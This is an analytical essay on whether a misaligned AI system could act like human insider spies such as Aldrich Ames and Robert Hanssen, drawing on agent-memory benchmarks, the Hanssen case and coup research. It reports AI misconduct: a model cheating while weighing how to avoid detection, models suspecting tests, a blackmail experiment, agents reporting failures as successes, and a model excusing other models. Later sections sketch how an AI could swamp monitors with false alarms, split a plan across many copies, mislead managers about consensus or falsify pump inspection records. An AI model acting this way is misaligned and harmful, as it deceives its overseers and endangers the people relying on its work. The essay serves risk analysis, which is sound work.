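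Anything an AI system needs later must be stored outside the model. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents in professional work, describes how this happens. A program called a harness runs the model, carries out its actions and selects what goes into its context window. The harness can save notes about earlier work, along with "skills", which are procedures the agent can reuse, and load the relevant ones in a later session. In products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, developers set this up in advance, but the agent can choose some of what to keep. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) explains that files, logs and past versions of documents also preserve the state of the work.

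An employee in an AI agent's position would have to rely on a handover file every Monday. The file might record that a manager approves payments but omit that she hesitated over one in March, because the hesitation seemed unimportant to whoever wrote it. People can sometimes recall such a detail months later, when another event makes it significant. An agent would have to find the original record, if there was one.

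Another disadvantage of written memory for a malicious insider is that the employer can read it. Ames could keep his plans in his head for nine years. A misaligned AI system would have to write its plan down, either openly or disguised as something harmless, or work it out again in each session. Working it out again may be quite practical if the same model with the same aims tends to reach the same conclusion, but the system then couldn't build on anything it had learned and not recorded.

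### Whether agents improve with time in one workplace

An agent's scores may rise over a series of tasks simply because the later tasks were easier. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the agent with an identical one whose memory has been wiped. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, made this comparison in six kinds of work and calculated how much of the possible improvement each agent achieved:

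gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 with no experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. By this measure, the best system that Asawa and colleagues tested, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained 25.4 per cent. It kept the full history of its work in its context window, and most systems designed to manage memory did worse.

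One of their tasks resembles learning how an unfamiliar office works. The agent answered 40 questions about a database with unhelpful names and inconsistent conventions, such as recording electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. Halfway through, the owners moved the data and some of these conventions changed. Experience helped with this task and with sales forecasts, but it made little difference when the best system worked on a codebase, where human developers keep improving for years. The test covered only dozens of problems at a time and used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

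*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) included newer models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked through series of related machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. Experience sped up their work more reliably than it improved their final results. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead had fallen to 1.2 points, and three of the five models did slightly worse with experience than without.

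*Continual Learning Exam* is more like a job. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments for someone in a particular profession, and later assignments depend on earlier ones. In one task, an engineer lists the faults fixed in a newer version of a chip design, then needs the list again to repair the old version and warn customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments. This score doesn't measure memory directly, because an agent could fail for other reasons, and an agent that failed one assignment also lost the rest of the series.

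Experience can also make an agent worse. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), agents repeated the same kinds of simulated office work on a second day, and their overall scores fell when they used what they had learned on the first, though they improved on the hard tasks. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens when a workplace changes without the agent being told. In one example, an agent learned to list people under "attendees" when it scheduled a meeting. The calendar service then renamed the field "guests". The agent kept using the old name, and the service accepted the request but saved a meeting with no guests. The agent reported success.

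| What the agent had before the final task | Success with incomplete documentation | Success with complete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 63% | 88–100% |
| Experience that was still valid | 100% | 100% |
| Experience from before the change | 23% | 26–49% |

Of the 348 failures with complete documentation, the agents reported 347 as successes. Xu and colleagues tested six models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. They note that people make a similar mistake when they keep using a familiar method even though a better one is available.

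These results count against premise 4 when an insider needs knowledge that takes months to build up. They matter less when a plan needs only a few facts from the files, since an agent can find those in its first session. An AI system seems to benefit less from long service than a person does, and it may also need less of it.

### Talking and being present

The surveys of new employees showed that newcomers learn a lot from colleagues, and an AI system can also ask colleagues questions, on a chat service. Its questions may attract less suspicion than an employee's because people expect an assistant to ask for instructions. However, an employer can search the AI system's conversations, whereas an employee can ask about the alarm over lunch without leaving a transcript.

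*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models learn from other people. In one of its tests, an agent saw an example of a calculation and then tried a similar one. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94 per cent of the new problems when the example came with an explanation and computer code, but only 6 per cent when it came with the answer alone. GPT-5.4's score fell from 78 to 34 per cent. Some of the benefit must have come from the code, which the agent could adapt without understanding the explanation. Even so, an agent that sees only what colleagues decided may learn much less than one whose colleagues explain how they reached the decision.

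In the other test, agents could ask up to 20 questions to work out the hidden explanation of a strange story, which their partner knew. Without hints, the best of five models scored 44 out of 100, even after seeing the solutions to six earlier stories. Agents sometimes repeated an idea the partner had already rejected, or stopped after finding one plausible twist. Finding out what a colleague knows takes similar persistence, although these models were not the latest and a colleague may volunteer more than yes or no.

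Employees also learn things that nobody tells them. Ames could see that guards didn't check bags, and a clerk can hear a manager sigh before signing something. An AI system has only the cameras, recordings or messages that the organisation connects it to. It might follow two hundred chat channels at once, which no employee could do, but it would miss anything that people say only in the corridor. So the comparison doesn't support premise 4 for this kind of knowledge, unless organisations start recording much more of what their staff say.

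### How trust is earned

Martin and Mercer judge a person's trustworthiness by whether they mean well, behave ethically, can do the job and do what they say they will. They think good intentions are harder to define for a machine, but that the other three criteria apply reasonably well to AI. Colleagues usually form such judgements over years, and an employer may relax its checks as a result, as employers did for some of the managers in the American fraud cases.

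An organisation can come to trust an AI system much faster than an employee. A firm that buys a model may give it access to every customer's account on its first day, because the model did well in tests or the previous version caused no trouble. Martin and Mercer also worry that users may stop checking a model that is usually right, and that one very damaging lie could then go unnoticed. The model wouldn't need to plan this, since good work alone would lead users to stop checking.

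This makes premise 3 more plausible, because a new AI system with the same access as a long-serving employee can do as much damage. But an employer can also withdraw its trust in the system overnight. Many copies of a model may work at once, so a fault in one copy is a reason to restrict them all.

### Whether the comparison makes software too human

Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with early attempts to teach apes language, and objected to describing models in terms that suit humans better. They were criticising experiments, but their objection also applies to calling software an insider, because the word suggests disloyalty and betrayal.

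Martin and Mercer raise this problem themselves, noting that biologists learned more than a century ago to be careful about attributing human characteristics to other species. They reply that biologists also found real similarities between species, and that a comparison can suggest useful ideas even if the mechanisms are completely different. They don't think a language model that misleads someone intends to deceive. In their view, it neither knows nor cares whether what it says is true.

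One of their examples of AI insiders shows why the objection is worth taking seriously. A small robot "kidnapped" twelve larger ones from a showroom by asking about their working hours and inviting them home. A robot can send signals that make others follow it without wanting their company, so the story is weak evidence of anything like human disloyalty.

More recent research makes it harder to dismiss every such description as a metaphor. Graves discusses an Anthropic technique that translates some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the translation indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection, which its visible answer did not reveal. The translation is partial, and "considering" is a human word, but the finding suggests that something inside the model was tracking whether people would notice.

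The objection is weaker against premise 4 than against claims about motive. Experimenters can test whether software finds the unchecked invoices, however they describe the way it does so. It is much riskier to assume that software will respond to a warning or a pay rise as an employee would.

### Screening, loyalty and fear of punishment

Before organisations trust people, they check their identities, criminal records and past jobs, and sometimes look for debts or psychological problems. Martin and Mercer see a rough equivalent for AI in model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its test results. They also imagine an official body that keeps records of wrongdoing by AI systems. But a model card is more like a CV than a reference from a former employer, because the developer that wants to sell the model usually writes it.

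AI models are easier to examine than people in other ways. Graves points out that an intelligence agency can't look inside an officer's mind, whereas developers can copy a model, pause it, study its internal activity and question it thousands of times. She argues that an agency should recheck its models regularly, as it reinvestigates its staff, because training methods and known faults change. But a model may recognise that it is being tested. Graves reports that Anthropic's translations of internal activity showed two of its models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, suspecting a test in more cases than their written answers revealed. People can mislead examiners too, as Ames did when he passed two polygraph tests, but a model's internal activity gives examiners a second source of evidence.

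Loyalty restrains many employees who know enough to do harm, but it can fail. According to Martin and Mercer, most known human insiders turned against their employers after joining, some after a demotion or a personal crisis. An AI system has no debts or marriage and, as they observe, doesn't take out grievances on its manager. Graves also rules out the traditional motives of money, ideology, coercion and ego. An AI system therefore lacks some common causes of betrayal, but also attachments that keep people honest, such as friendship with colleagues or pride in the service.

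Training is the closest developers can come to making a model loyal. Martin and Mercer raise the possibility of also telling it that it is a happy employee who loves its job. A model's behaviour can change while it is in use, as an employee's can, but this doesn't require a grievance. New data may affect it, an outsider may slip it false instructions, or developers may gradually alter its standing instructions until it acts differently.

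Fear of punishment deters people because they have something to lose. Ames said he might not have approached the KGB if he had known a polygraph test was only a year away. Martin and Mercer note that it is unclear whether an AI system can meaningfully be held accountable. They use deterrence for AI to mean discouraging foreign states or criminals who might plant or manipulate a system. That would not deter a system that has developed unwanted aims by itself.

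Pistillo and colleagues want the government to adapt the measures it uses for people. At a minimum, they want it to test AI models in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously and keep strengthening the controls on what they can do. None of these measures depends on loyalty or fear. They also want clear rules for when a model loses its access. For an employee, such rules would be a threat as well as a safeguard.

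The threat of losing its access might make a misaligned AI system behave well for as long as it expected to be caught, if it needed that access to achieve its aims. But the threat could also prompt it to misbehave. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the fictional company was already planning to replace the model, so good behaviour would not have saved it. AI developers also replace their models every few months, however well the models behave.

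## Mistakes, detection and the step from theft to larger plans

An early, clumsy mistake by an AI system would not necessarily expose it, though people who expect such a mistake usually assume it would. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, trace it to the system and stop the system, and an organisation can manage one of these steps without the next. But the success of human insiders such as Aldrich Ames and Edward Snowden is weak evidence that an AI system could carry out a larger plan, because they took secrets and handed them over, which is much easier than making a whole institution do what one wants.

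### Robert Hanssen's first secrets

Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow on and off for 21 years. The main public account of his case is *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating the Espionage Activities* (2003), a summary by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General of a much longer classified report. The investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and questioned Hanssen at length.

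Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976. After two years in Gary, Indiana, he moved to New York, where he arranged a transfer to Soviet counterintelligence within six months. In November 1979, eight months after the transfer, he delivered a package to an officer of the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service. He had been at the FBI for three years and ten months.

Before the transfer, he had already learned some of what he could sell. While still on a criminal squad, he spent hours in an unmonitored room of closed files, reading about Soviet espionage cases he had no reason to see, and identified some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources. This is among the best evidence that a person can learn something very valuable within months by reading alone, although it depended on the FBI leaving the room open.

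Hanssen stopped spying in 1981, after his wife found him with a message from the GRU. He started again in October 1985 by writing to the KGB, stopped in December 1991, and resumed in 1999.

### What the FBI noticed

Hanssen's behaviour attracted attention several times.

| Date | What came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 1987 | He revealed secrets to a Soviet defector he was questioning | Colleagues tried informally to limit his access, but nobody recorded the breach |
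| 1990 | His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash | The supervisor dismissed the report |
| 1992–94 | He broke into colleagues' computers and read files on Soviet cases | He reported it himself, as if to reveal a security flaw, and nobody questioned this |
| 1993 | Russia protested that an FBI agent had approached one of its officers | The FBI investigated but did not identify him |
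| 1995–2000 | FBI specialists found password-breaking software on his computer | He said he needed it to connect a colour printer |

The brother-in-law and the supervisor remember their conversation very differently. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General believed the supervisor had heard enough to justify some follow-up, but no rule required him to pass the report on.

In four of the five episodes, someone at the FBI knew that Hanssen was behaving oddly. The FBI also knew that it was losing Soviet sources. In late 1986 it learned that the Soviets had arrested its two most important sources, both KGB officers. Hanssen had named them in October 1985, four months after Ames did. The FBI had no central office to collect unfavourable reports about its own employees, and nobody connected Hanssen's behaviour with the lost sources.

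Hanssen's approach to a GRU officer in 1993 is the clearest example of a failed plan that did not expose the person behind it. He walked up to the officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building and said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB under the name Ramon Garcia. He had also asked colleagues to look the officer up on the computer. The officer refused his package and reported him. The FBI investigated, but did not identify Hanssen, who followed the investigation through the bureau's own computer system.

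### Why tracing him took so long

The FBI noticed its losses about a year after Hanssen betrayed the two KGB officers, but it took another 14 years to trace the losses to him and about three months more to stop him. Tracing also took the longest in the Ames case, although the CIA did it in half the time. The American fraud victims took an average of 32 months to detect the fraud after the first theft.

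One reason was that employees had shared files so freely that the FBI could not work out who had known about the two officers. Another was that when the FBI searched in the 1990s for a spy reportedly more damaging than Ames, it decided early on that he worked at the CIA, and investigated an innocent CIA employee. Hanssen discovered this search in 1999 on the FBI's case management system and found out the suspect's name within a day. The FBI had sent the Justice Department a 70-page report on the suspect, and prosecutors were still reviewing the case when information identifying Hanssen arrived in late 2000. The FBI offered Hanssen a senior post at headquarters so that it could watch him, and arrested him on 18 February 2001, two months before he had to retire.

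Hanssen used what he knew of the FBI's methods, for example by never telling the Russians his name. But he banked much of the KGB's cash in his own name, a block from FBI headquarters. He repeatedly searched the case system for his name, his address and the places where he left packages. The system could record such searches, but the FBI examined the records only after an allegation against someone. The inspector general concluded that Hanssen avoided detection because the FBI's security was poor, not because he was unusually clever.

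Like the Ames case, the Hanssen case is weaker evidence for the insider argument because Hanssen mainly needed to know that nobody checked, and an employer can remove that advantage by checking. He told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. The inspector general recommended immediate alerts when someone opened a sensitive case without permission, and a way to catch employees who searched for signs that they were under investigation. According to Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007), a follow-up inquiry found that the FBI's system security had improved but some of the work was unfinished.

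### Whether an AI system would be easier to trace

An AI system trying to read closed files would have to request them from a computer, which could record each request. The employer can also keep the system's messages and often its written reasoning. Hanssen apparently left no such record of his hours in the file room. Investigators can also put a copy of the AI system in the same situation again to see whether it repeats the act, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but they could not do this with Hanssen.

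But records help only if somebody reads them, and an AI system may produce far more of them than a person does. Suppose that a monitor wrongly raises an alarm over one in every thousand harmless actions. An employee who takes 200 recorded actions a day would cause one false alarm in a five-day week, which a security officer could investigate properly. An AI system that takes 20,000 actions a day would cause 100 in the same week. The officer would soon welcome quick explanations, such as wanting to connect a printer.

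The employer could have a second AI system examine every alarm. The second system wouldn't get tired, but it might share the first one's blind spots or have a reason to excuse it, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently did when it misgraded other models' refusals.

It may also be hard to say who committed an act. OpenAI's model explored other machines under its owner's name, so someone reading a log might have identified the wrong party. Even if each AI system has its own login, investigators have to find out whether a harmful act came from the model, from its employer's instructions, or from an outsider who slipped false instructions into a document. Unlike Hanssen, who was one person, a model might run as a thousand copies that each take one small, innocent-looking step.

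An AI system's ordinary duties could also provide cover. Hanssen's excuse for breaking into his colleagues' computers, that he was exposing security flaws, would be even more plausible from an AI system whose job includes looking for them.

Stopping an AI system is technically simpler than arresting a spy, because its owner can withdraw its permissions from every copy within minutes. Doing so may disrupt an organisation that depends on the system for most of its work, so managers might want strong proof first. But they could not control a copy that had already reached a computer outside the organisation.

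An AI system's individual acts are probably easier to trace than a person's, at least where the employer gives each system its own identity and reviews the records. It seems harder to recognise which acts are worth tracing. The objection to the insider argument holds only if people do both before the system tries again.

### What outsiders do for a thief

Someone who passes on secrets may need to succeed only once, because other people can then use them. The KGB could arrest the men Ames named, and it also provided a go-between, money, and false explanations for the arrests. The journalists who received Snowden's files sorted them, worked out what many of them meant, and knew how to publish them. Neither man had to understand everything he took or act on it himself.

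Hanssen also had to know something about the outsiders. He chose the KGB over the GRU in 1985 because he thought it was more professional and paid better, a choice his work on Soviet intelligence had prepared him to make. Randy Jeffries, the messenger who telephoned the Soviet Military Office, handled his approach badly and ended up talking to the FBI. Outsiders can also be unreliable. Over about a year from 1999, the KGB several times failed to collect packages that Hanssen had left, and he resorted to sending a disk by post.

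The people an insider works with or approaches can also give the insider away. The GRU officer whom Hanssen approached in a garage reported him, and the inspector general recommended recruiting more foreign intelligence officers who might know of spies inside American agencies. An insider who works alone avoids this danger but has much more to do.

An AI system that copied the names of its employer's secret sources would still need to find a buyer or a way to use the names itself. To sell them, it would have to know who wanted them, how to contact that person unobserved, and how to tell a real buyer from an investigator. Money, passwords and computing time are easier to use directly. A misaligned AI system might also steal a copy of its own parameters, but it would need suitable computers and electricity to run the copy.

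Most of this is general knowledge, which AI models have plenty of. Choosing a trustworthy partner depends more on knowing particular people, whom the system may never have dealt with. Other copies of the same model might partly replace outsiders. They couldn't arrest anyone or publish a newspaper, but they could share the planning, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

### Plans that depend on many people

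Steering an institution usually means getting many people to change what they do. If a plan needs ten people to respond as predicted, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, it will work about 35 per cent of the time. With twenty people, the figure falls to 12 per cent. But real people watch one another, so their responses are not independent, and a plan may win over nearly everyone or nobody.

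Coups are useful evidence here because the plotters are insiders who attempt something much larger than theft. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive, so the plotters it covers are insiders by definition. It lists 457 attempts in 94 countries. In 227 of these, or 49.7 per cent, the plotters seized power and held it for at least seven days.

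The success rate of one-half, which seems high for such a difficult undertaking, excludes every plot that the authorities stopped before it came into the open. Powell and Thyne left these out because the press often misses them and governments sometimes invent them. They rejected 167 events from earlier lists of coups because nobody had openly tried to take control. Most of these were plots and rumours. Counting all 167 as failures would lower the success rate to 36 per cent. The true figure could be higher or lower, since some of these plots never existed and many other plots must have stayed secret.

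Plotters also choose when to act. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models them as acting as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution. In this model, a success rate near one-half measures how much risk plotters will accept, and is weak evidence of how hard governments are to overthrow. It doesn't mean that an insider picked at random would have an even chance of success.

Seven days is also a low standard, because an insider who wanted to direct an institution for years would have to keep predicting people's responses throughout.

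### Rank and shared expectations

*Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines which coup plotters succeed. Singh collected 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded, and divided the plotters into three levels. The top level consisted mostly of generals. The middle level consisted of majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, and the bottom level of ordinary soldiers and officers up to captain. He found that higher-ranking plotters were more likely to succeed.

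Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, examined 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, compared with 29 per cent for other officers. Albrecht and colleagues classified plotters by political position instead of rank alone. They counted Gamal Abdel Nasser, an Egyptian colonel, as an outsider when he led the 1952 coup and as an insider when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954, because by then he sat on the ruling council.

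Singh explains a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what they expect the others to do. An officer who backs the losing side may die or get his soldiers killed, so he joins whichever side he thinks will win, even if he dislikes it. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Generals have an advantage because their connections and influence make the claim easier to believe.

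If Singh is right, knowing what people privately think is not enough to predict what they will do. The reviewer in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that most citizens rejected military rule, but now accepts that this was a mistake. An AI system that had read every officer's e-mails might make the same mistake, because it would also need to know what each officer expected the others to do.

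A plot can fail even when the insiders behind it know the institution thoroughly. Few people can have known Soviet institutions better than the senior security officials who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes that the coup failed although all the high-level officers supported it. According to Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded people that the plotters were old men whose troops were deserting them, and the plotters came to doubt that their own orders would work.

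Singh's critics think he gives too much weight to expectations. Orbach points to Japan in February 1936, when junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo and some undecided colleagues seemed ready to join them. The emperor then ordered the army to put the rising down, and nobody with influence could support it any longer. Beliefs about the emperor's authority determined what people expected. In Turkey in 2016, rebels captured a major television station and broadcast their claim to power, but President Erdoğan answered through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana.

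Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, adds that such theories must be combined with knowledge of the particular country, because a coup in a country where coups are routine differs from one that breaks a long tradition of elected government. These objections all make the plotter's task harder, because plotters have to understand both the logic of coordination and which local loyalties might quickly overturn everyone's expectations.

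### How far coups resemble an AI system's position

An AI system has no rank and usually has little authority, even when its access is very wide, so it is more like the lieutenants than the generals. The coup data support the earlier doubt about whether the two roles are alike (premise 3 of the insider argument). But the data don't separate the effects of authority from those of knowledge. A general gives orders, knows more people, and has seen more of how the army works, and any of these might explain his success.

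An AI system that drafted messages for two hundred managers might try to create shared expectations by telling each of them that the others had already agreed to a change. The agent that used false identities against a software maintainer attempted something similar on a small scale. The trick would fail if two managers discussed the change in person. It would be more dangerous in an organisation whose staff communicate mostly through the same AI system.

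Capozza's model suggests that human plotters and AI systems may also differ in how long they wait to act. A human plotter who fails may be hanged, so he has a strong reason to wait for good odds. A misaligned AI system that expects its owners to replace it soon has less to lose by failing, so it might act even when its chances are poor. This would make early, visible failures more likely, as the objection predicts, but the model concerns human elites and nobody has tested it on AI systems.

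Coups are also open and sudden, while an AI system might steer an institution quietly over months by changing which options reach the people in charge. Powell and Thyne's figures exclude secret influence of that kind, so they don't measure how often it works.

### When theft or sabotage is enough

Someone who accepts all this could still reply that a misaligned AI system can cause serious harm without taking over anything. Hanssen was poorly suited to leading a coup. He was awkward, his subordinates found him distant, and in 1994 the FBI removed him as chief of a unit, partly because he managed it so badly. Yet the inspector general calls him the most damaging spy in the FBI's history. His betrayals contributed to the deaths of at least three sources, and he gave the KGB American plans for nuclear war. He did this mostly with documents, which AI systems are very good at reading.

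Theft and quiet sabotage are also easier to plan because they usually depend on people carrying on as normal. Suppose an AI system at a water company falsely records that a pump has passed its inspection. The engineers will trust the record and move on to the next pump, as they do every week. The system can learn that habit from years of old records. To take control of the company, it would need the same engineers to obey someone they had never obeyed before, and the old records might contain no example of that.

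Sabotage doesn't need an outside organisation like the KGB either, since the pump will fail on its own. The AI system would still have to know which pump mattered and whether anyone checked the records against the machine, but the workplace experiments suggest that good models can sometimes find a few local facts like these within minutes.

The reply narrows what the insider argument can establish. Evidence from thieves makes it plausible that an AI system could steal or sabotage, but a claim about control needs evidence about how people respond to something new. A successful theft might help with a larger plan, for instance by giving the system money or a copy of itself outside the company, but the later steps would still depend on other people. A theft that somebody notices could also give people the warning they hope for, but the FBI had such a warning in late 1986 and was still employing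 Hanssen 14 years later.
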